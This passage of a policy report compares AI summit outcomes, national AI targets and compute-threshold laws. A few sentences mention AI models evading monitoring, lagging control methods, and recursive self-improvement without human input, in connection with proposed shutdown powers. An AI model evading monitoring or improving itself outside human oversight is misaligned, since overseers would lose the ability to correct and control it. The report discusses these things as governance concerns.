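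The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated.

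Britain urged the panel to publish its rules for writing reports and handling disagreement. China wanted the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, meaning helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

The panel presented its preliminary report when the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarize several findings that come with numbers:

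- The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.
- The software tasks that AI agents can handle double in length or difficulty about every four to seven months.
- Reliable methods of controlling these agents are developing more slowly.

The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicize the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* makes none either.

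Even the attendance is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 UN member states took part. The co-chairs reported delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants in their summary, which CADE covered in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. All 193 states could attend, but the co-chairs' 163 is probably the best count of government delegations.

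The United States took part despite its objections, though not at a high level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That fits the New Delhi declaration, where access to AI takes up several sections and safety is absent. It also suggests that governments other than those of France and India favoured the broader agenda.

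After two days, the co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants broadly agreed that AI brings promise and risk, that gaps in computing power and skills persist, that governments must protect human rights and children, and that nobody can govern AI alone. None of the four areas has a target. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did propose one, urging that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, but he could not commit any government to it.

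The countries that promised in Paris to start a panel and a dialogue did so within 17 months, but they had promised only a report and a forum to discuss it. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* noted that military AI is outside the dialogue's mandate. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

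### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit in the series will take place a month later, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, offered in New Delhi to host it. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" was missing from the New Delhi declaration.

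The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to direct the summit. Part of her job is to encourage "potential initiatives and outcomes". Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will discuss ideas beforehand at meetings called Road to Geneva. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Schneider promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, which could include the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that AI governance must be "operational" and that his country wanted to emphasize the participation of developing countries.

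Switzerland expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the 2027 Geneva summit. Sponsors may contribute but must have no influence over its strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

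## National AI strategies: targets for money, computing power and adoption

The governments that left numbers out of the Paris and New Delhi texts have set many numerical targets in their national AI strategies, the published plans for developing, using and regulating AI at home. The first strategies promised money for research. Those in force in late 2026 also set targets for chips, computing capacity and the share of firms or citizens using AI, often to be met by a given year.

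The table lists the main targets in date order. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI models.

| Plan | Target | Baseline given with it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | C$125 million for AI research and talent | Not applicable | Five years |
| India, March 2024 | 10,000 or more GPUs | None | None |
| United Kingdom, January 2025 | 20 times the public AI computing capacity | 21 AI exaFLOPS, added in July 2025 | 2030 |
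| United Kingdom, as of January 2026 | 10 million workers trained in AI skills | None | 2030 |
| EU, April 2025 | Up to five "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 AI processors | Up to 25,000 at the best existing sites | None |
| EU, April 2025 | At least triple data-centre capacity | None | 2030 to 2032 |
| China, 2025 | Over 70%, then over 90%, uptake of smart devices and AI agents | None | 2027, then 2030 |
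| Japan, December 2025 (draft) | 50%, then 80%, of people using generative AI | About 25% | None |
| South Korea, as of June 2026 | 50,000 GPUs | 13,000 being deployed | End of 2030 |
| Canada, June 2026 | 60% of businesses using AI | 12% | 2034 |
| Canada, June 2026 | 850 megawatts of computing capacity, proposed by partners | None | 2030 |

### From research money to chip counts

Canada launched the first national AI strategy in 2017. The federal government put C$125 million into attracting and keeping researchers, mainly through three institutes that are still running: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that the research chairs programme behind the institutes has funded more than 150 researchers.

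It also reports that only 12% of Canadian businesses use AI to produce goods or services, and that nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up headquartered abroad. Canada got the researchers it paid for but not much of the economic benefit. That probably explains why the 2026 plan moves the focus from research and talent to adoption, sovereignty and infrastructure, a shift described in AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

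Britain's early plans were vaguer. In 2017 ministers wrote that Britain would "lead the world in safe and ethical use" of data and AI, and in 2021 they published a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes both. Neither aim has a unit, so a later government could decide for itself whether it had been met.

India was one of the first countries to promise chips. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) and a plan to build 10,000 or more GPUs through public-private partnership, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. A minister's answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, gave the period as five years.

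By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India had 38,000 GPUs, and the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). The 38,000 were nearly four times India's target, with three years of the mission left. India may have moved unusually fast, but the target was probably also low. Ministers set it before worldwide demand for AI chips had grown to its present level, and they worded it as a minimum.

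In 2024 South Korea's government was aiming for ten AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion) and 200,000 specialists by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"*. It then planned to secure 30,000 GPUs by 2030, and a minister told officials to get them by early 2027. The government later raised the target to 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2030. In May 2026 the science ministry spoke of 260,000 by 2030, Asia Business Daily reported.

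About 13,000 chips were then being deployed. That is 43% of the first target, 26% of the second and 5% of the third, so a percentage tells readers very little unless they know which target it refers to. The third isn't really the same kind of target, because it matches a supply deal with Nvidia, the American chipmaker, in which most of the chips were for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

Korean officials also use international rankings. The Korea AI Action Plan, approved in February 2026, has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations for making the country one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea to officially launch 'two-track' strategy to develop text-based, physical AI models* quotes a presidential aide as saying that Korea already had the third-largest AI infrastructure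 by number of GPUs, but he seems to have included the whole Nvidia order, much of which had yet to arrive. A ranking also depends on what other countries do, so Korea could complete all 99 tasks without reaching the top three.

### Twenty times what?

In January 2025 the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* accepted a recommendation to expand public computing capacity "by at least 20x by 2030". The size of that increase depends on the baseline, which officials set six months later in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The roadmap promises to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of machines for researchers and companies, from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

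Ministers made the promise about ten times as demanding by measuring it from 2025 instead of 2024. Capacity in 2024 was only 2 exaFLOPS, according to an infographic the UK government published in January 2026. Twenty times that would have been 40 exaFLOPS, and Britain was already halfway there by 2025.

In the UK government's one-year progress report, also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers wrote that they were "already making good" on the twentyfold expansion and gave as an example Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025. But Isambard-AI is almost certainly part of the 21 exaFLOPS from which the expansion starts, so it can't also count as progress, though a planned sixfold increase at Cambridge can.

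The spending also comes late in the period. The government has set aside more than £1 billion for the expansion and expects annual spending to pass £300 million in 2029. In *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the trade body techUK said that the planned growth of the resource did not seem to be based on a proper understanding of what computing power the country needed.

The British government's skills target is to train 10 million workers by 2030, but it reports progress in courses, saying that it and its partners have delivered a million since June 2025. Someone who takes four short courses counts four times in that total and at most once toward the target. The government also reported that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions, but this is its own assessment, and the count gives a new webpage the same weight as a new supercomputer.

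### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) contains more dates than any of the other plans. Most of its actions have a target quarter, so an outsider can check them almost as soon as they fall due.

Some targets have slipped. The Commission wrote that all the selected AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with support for AI developers, would be fully operational by the end of 2025, but its web page on the plan sets a 2026 deadline for at least 13 of them. In April 2026 the count was 19, so the EU exceeded the number after extending the deadline. The larger gigafactories were still "coming soon", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. The Commission had promised "up to" five, which set no minimum.

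The target for data centres looks the hardest to meet. The Commission wants to at least triple capacity within five to seven years, but says that permits for a data centre in Europe often take more than 48 months. If a developer applied on the day the plan came out and waited 48 months for a permit, one to three years would be left for construction. The Commission wants a law to speed up permits, so the target partly depends on how quickly the member states and the European Parliament pass it.

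The United States set hardly any targets of this kind. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, mostly without amounts or deadlines. American companies were already building on a scale that few public programmes could match. The UK government put the big cloud companies' commitments for 2025 alone at over $300 billion, roughly 200 times what it planned to spend on its own expansion over five years. The White House concentrated on clearing obstacles for those companies, which did not require a target number of chips.

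### Counting the users

China's main target is for adoption. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the cabinet document behind the AI Plus initiative, calls for a "penetration rate" above 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

It isn't clear whether the percentage in China's 2027 target is a share of people, companies, devices sold or something else. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that there is no guidance on how officials will measure it. Japanese officials put the use of generative AI in China at 81.2%, according to Yeni Şafak, so if a person who uses a chatbot counts, China had passed the target before announcing it. The target would be extremely ambitious if it referred to the share of factories that run on AI agents. Local officials under pressure to report success have a reason to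 prefer the first reading.

In Japan, 26.7% of people used generative AI, far below the roughly 80% that Japanese officials estimate for China. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) reported that the government's draft plan aimed to raise Japan's share to 50% and eventually 80%, and to attract 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) of private investment.

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) also aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", a goal with no unit of measurement. Ministers intended to update the plan every year and add an investment target in summer 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). The Cabinet Office's July revision (2026) has a section on following up the plan. Annual revision makes progress easier to track, but it also lets ministers change a target they are about to miss.

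Canada's target for businesses is the best specified of the three, with a baseline, an end point and a year, but the baseline and end point don't quite measure the same thing. The 12% baseline is Statistics Canada's figure for businesses that used AI "to produce goods or services", while the government wants 60% to "have adopted AI tools" by 2034. Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI, so a looser survey question could raise the figure most of the way to 60% without any company changing what it does.

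On the stricter definition the target is steep. Businesses' own plans implied a rise from 12% to 14.5% by mid-2026, or 2.5 percentage points in a year. To get from there to 60% by mid-2034, Canada would need:

(60 − 14.5) ÷ 8 = 5.7 percentage points a year

That is more than double the planned pace, every year for eight years. It is possible, since adoption of a new technology often speeds up after a slow start.

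Some of Canada's other numbers are less precise. In one list the government promises to help create "up to 250,000" jobs through AI by 2031, but later in the same document it projects "over 250,000". The plan's spending comes to more than C$2 billion, though Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that this total includes both new measures and ones the government had already announced.

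### Comparing 50,000 chips with twentyfold growth

Korea aims to have 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2030, and Britain aims for 20 times its 2025 computing capacity by the same year. Comparing the size of these targets requires converting both to the same unit.

The British side is easy once the baseline is known:

20 × 21 = 420 AI exaFLOPS

On the Korean side the missing figure is the speed of each chip. Nvidia advertises about 4 petaFLOPS for its H100 chip and about 9 for the newer B200. (A petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS.) Both ratings are for 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip works with heavily rounded numbers, and both assume a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. If Korea bought only one type of chip, its total would be:

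- **H100:** 50,000 × 4 = 200,000 petaFLOPS, or 200 exaFLOPS
- **B200:** 50,000 × 9 = 450,000 petaFLOPS, or 450 exaFLOPS

Korea's target is less than half of Britain's if it buys the older chip, and slightly larger if it buys the newer one. The two targets are equal if Korea's 50,000 chips average 8.4 petaFLOPS each (Britain's 420 exaFLOPS ÷ 50,000). Korea is buying over several years, so its average will depend on how many of the chips it buys in the later years.

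This assumes that both governments count the same kind of calculation. A chip does fewer calculations per second when it works with more precise numbers. With 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's rating halves and Korea's total falls to 100 exaFLOPS. In its explanation of the unit, the British government doesn't say which arithmetic it used.

Korea and Britain seem to count computing power differently. Korea planned a National AI Computing Center with 1 exaFLOPS of capacity at a cost of up to 2.5 trillion won, Asia Business Daily reported. Britain expects to add 399 AI exaFLOPS for a broadly similar sum, a little over £1 billion. Britain is very unlikely to get hundreds of times as much computing for its money. Most of the gap probably arises because the Korean figure refers to the more exact arithmetic that scientific simulations need.

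The comparison also depends on who can use the machines. Britain's target covers a public service, part of which will be rented from cloud companies. Korea spent about 1.46 trillion won on its first 13,000 GPUs and placed them with three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Universities, research institutes and small firms are supposed to have access to Korea's 50,000 GPUs, so the two targets are reasonably similar in who can use the machines. The 260,000 figure is not comparable in this respect because it includes chips that companies bought for themselves.

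Britain has promised a level of capacity in 2030, so a machine that wears out before then doesn't count. Korea has promised to "secure" chips, which could mean counting every chip it has ever bought, even those that have since worn out. The difference matters because the British government warned in 2025 that most of its public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

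Canada uses a third unit, the megawatt. Its partners have proposed 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, about 15% of the 5.5 gigawatts that the government thinks commercial users will need. Britain also has a power target of 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, according to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. Megawatts are useful for planning an electricity grid, but converting them to exaFLOPS requires knowing how efficient the chips are and how much of the power is used for cooling.

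### What the same plans promise about safety

National AI strategies are mostly precise about chips and vague about risk, with several exceptions. This is the pattern we would expect if governments avoid numbers only when they write about safety.

| Plan | Main promises on safety | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| India | Tools, guidelines and checklists with which developers assess themselves | Documents, number unstated |
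| United Kingdom | £240 million for the AI Security Institute | Money |
| EU | Help for companies in complying with the AI Act, including a service desk by summer 2025 | A named deliverable with a date |
| United States | Testing of frontier models for risks to national security | None |
| China (manufacturing plan) | "Comprehensively enhance safety and security governance capabilities" | None |
| Japan | More staff for its AI Safety Institute | Staff |
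| South Korea | A safety institute and duties for companies, set out in a separate law | An institute and legal duties |
| Canada | C$50 million for its AI Safety Institute, a certification scheme and online safety laws | Money and named deliverables, without dates |

In China's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. In the next sentence they promise to improve "safety and security governance", but give no number. The translators note that the Chinese word covers both protection from accidents and protection from attack, so it isn't certain which of the two the officials meant.

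Britain, Canada and Japan are the clearest exceptions because their safety promises can be counted, though only by what the government puts in. By January 2026, Britain's institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, but no one had set beforehand how many models it should test or what should happen to one that failed. The British government also guarantees the institute its own share of public computing power, though its ten-point plan doesn't say how large that share will be. This is the only case where safety and growth compete for the same resource.

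Europe and Korea had a better reason for leaving safety numbers out of their strategies. They had already passed laws on AI, so their strategies alone understate what they have done on safety. According to the OECD, the Korean law includes transparency, safety and accountability duties.

One safety-related promise in Canada's plan sets a standard for how the AI itself must behave, which spending on an institute does not. The government says that AI systems it deploys "will perform equally well in both official languages". An auditor could test this by giving a system the same tasks in English and French and comparing the error rates. The promise has no date, and unequal service is much less serious than the catastrophic harms that worried the governments at Bletchley.

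This sample has only eight plans, all from large economies. The OECD's Policy Navigator, a database covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, would allow a wider test, but its entries vary in detail. The entry for Korea's GPU purchase gives a budget and a quantity, while the entry for Japan's plan, the OECD's *AI Basic Plan* (2026), opens with a summary of policy directions. A count of targets based on the summaries alone would therefore partly reflect how thoroughly officials had filled in the form.

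Canada's government calls trust "the north star" of its AI strategy but set no target for it. Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason, because the government has figures for trust. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and 36% of Canadians think AI is harmful to society, while 34% think it is good. For business adoption, the government used its figure as a baseline and set a target for 2034.

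## Numbers that governments wrote into law

The countries at Seoul never agreed on a joint risk threshold, but several governments set their own for companies under their jurisdiction. Between October 2023 and December 2025, the United States, the EU, South Korea, California and New York each adopted a numerical threshold for advanced AI models, measured in training compute.

These laws are some evidence that governments will accept measurable limits on AI. The strength of that evidence depends on what happens when a company exceeds a limit, because a law can require the company to file a report or forbid it to go any further.

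### Two lines, a factor of ten apart

President Biden signed the American rule two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical or biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Ministers at Seoul later defined severe risk in a similar way.

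That description alone didn't make clear which models qualified, so the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The reports covered training plans, safety test results, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

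When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that passed this threshold had to report it but did not need permission to continue. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so the reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and has more serious consequences. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it can argue that its model does not pose that risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as how many businesses use it.

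Once a model has this status, its provider must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the extracts from Article 55 in the compliance guide *GPAI models*. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the Commission adopted guidelines on them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines a year later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

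### Korea, California and New York

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country hosted the Seoul summit, and the law took effect in January 2026. Legislators left the compute figure to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 and added conditions about a system's technology and likely effects. The developer of a covered system must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small amount for a leading developer.

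California's SB 53 also took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by leaving those stages out of the count.

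The law also uses revenue to set each company's duties. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to National Law Review, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Seoul ministers wrote "severe" without giving figures of this kind.

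But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Companies can be fined mainly for failing to publish or report, or for not following their own frameworks.

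GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Requiring companies to disclose what they do gives policymakers evidence for later rules. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

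New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the same compute threshold. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California's deadlines depend on how severe the incident is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

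| Rule | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other conditions | Risk management over the system's life, with results sent to a ministry | In force |
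| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A transparency report, and a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

Governments have accepted these measurable thresholds as triggers for extra duties, not as limits on compute. A developer could train a model with a hundred times as much compute in any of these places if it did the required work. The EU comes closest to a limit because the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it would have to justify the order by the model's risks, not its compute.

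### Which side of the line is a model on?

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate for a standard language model whose developer has published its size and the amount of text used in training. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, a parameter being one of the model's adjustable numbers. Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. So:

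training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model that the safety institutes chose for their first joint test, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the European threshold and 38% of the threshold in the other four rules. The model is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but isn't a frontier model in California. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

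Outsiders can check the result from the hardware. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta got roughly 40% of that speed in practice:

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

The two estimates differ by about 16%, which doesn't matter because neither is close to a legal threshold. But an outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed the chips ran at full speed would get 1.1 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above the American threshold. When a company publishes neither chip-hours nor model size, as is now common, outsiders have to guess most of these inputs.

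### Stronger models from less compute

The figure of 10^26 operations was meant to single out the most capable models, but it seems to be becoming less reliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from each operation.

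A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated under those conditions. If developers learn every year to reach the same ability with a third of the compute, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24, in 2026. That is below even the European threshold, though the model would be no less dangerous.

If Kaplan is right, most of the Claude models from 2026 are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, since one sufficiently large model qualifies it, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to models above the state's compute threshold. European law would still cover models below that threshold if they took more than 10^25 operations to train.

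This evidence warrants caution because it is one company's account of its own models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding the threshold. If so, the laws still cover the company's strongest models but miss a group just behind them, some of which may have led the field when they came out.

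The obvious alternatives also have problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

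A limit on loss would not account for what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI. That would probably track danger more closely, but a developer can't know the results before training the model.

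Developers can plan training compute in advance, which is its great advantage as a legal measure. The Center for Data Innovation, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), argued for updating the definition and warned that one drawn too broadly would burden fairly harmless models. Legislators had partly foreseen the need for updates. Article 51 of the EU's Act, in the copy published by DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether companies could tell beforehand if they were covered, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first test but, given Kaplan's disclosure, rather badly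 on the second. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high.

The governor's office wants to go further. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same compute threshold that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He did so partly because a rule aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. In November 2026 his administration recommended giving the state the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed state-set safety standards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, where an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such a cap would be a real limit, but these are only recommendations, and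 officials would still have to decide what to count.

### Chip quotas for other countries

The US government once set a true ceiling on AI chip purchases by other countries. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries had a national quota.

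The unit was "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. This removes the difficulty that made the British and Korean computing targets so hard to compare, since a chip gets about the same score whether it works in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824. The standard quota through 2027 was 790 million:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

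A government could double its country's chip allowance by reaching a security agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the allowance. Companies that passed a security review had separate, larger allowances. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's executive order had used for reporting.

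Counting the United States, 12 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the EU were in the favoured group. China was barred, and the other 15, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore and Kenya, faced quotas. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the Commission objected publicly.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries placed in the second tier.

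The most precise limits of the period were the quotas that the United States set for other countries, and the next US administration dropped them before they took effect. The quotas show that officials could define a workable unit for AI hardware when they wanted to, but not that any state was willing to accept such limits itself, because the countries with quotas had never agreed to them and the United States had exempted itself.

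### A treaty and a nuclear pledge

Governments also made two commitments in 2024 that were firmer than the summit texts but contained no quantity.

The first is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Unlike the summit declarations, the treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. They must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, have measures for identifying and reducing risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

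The treaty's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each state can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Under the coding rule, it has an actor and verbs of action but no quantity. It sets one date, by requiring each party to report within two years of joining on what it has done. A conference of the parties discusses how the treaty is working, which is a mild form of checking.

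The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel and Norway were among those that signed the treaty on the first day. Canada and Japan signed during the Paris summit in February 2025, and Switzerland followed in March. The United States and the United Kingdom had signed a treaty on AI five months before they refused to endorse a non-binding statement in Paris. Only the American government had changed in between. Signing also commits a state to little until it ratifies. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and at the end of 2025 it still lacked them.

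The other commitment is a sentence from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included it in its own account of the meeting, but there was no signed joint document. It seems fair to count it as a categorical pledge, because a single launch decided by a machine would break it, although a strict coder would fail it for the verb "affirmed".

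Nobody checks whether the United States and China keep this pledge, and checking would be very hard because neither would let foreigners inspect its nuclear command systems. Both sides also gave up little. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, along with Britain and France, and leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons away from software. Still, it is remarkable that the two countries accepted a fairly clear prohibition on the most dangerous use of AI they could name.

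### Washington in 2026

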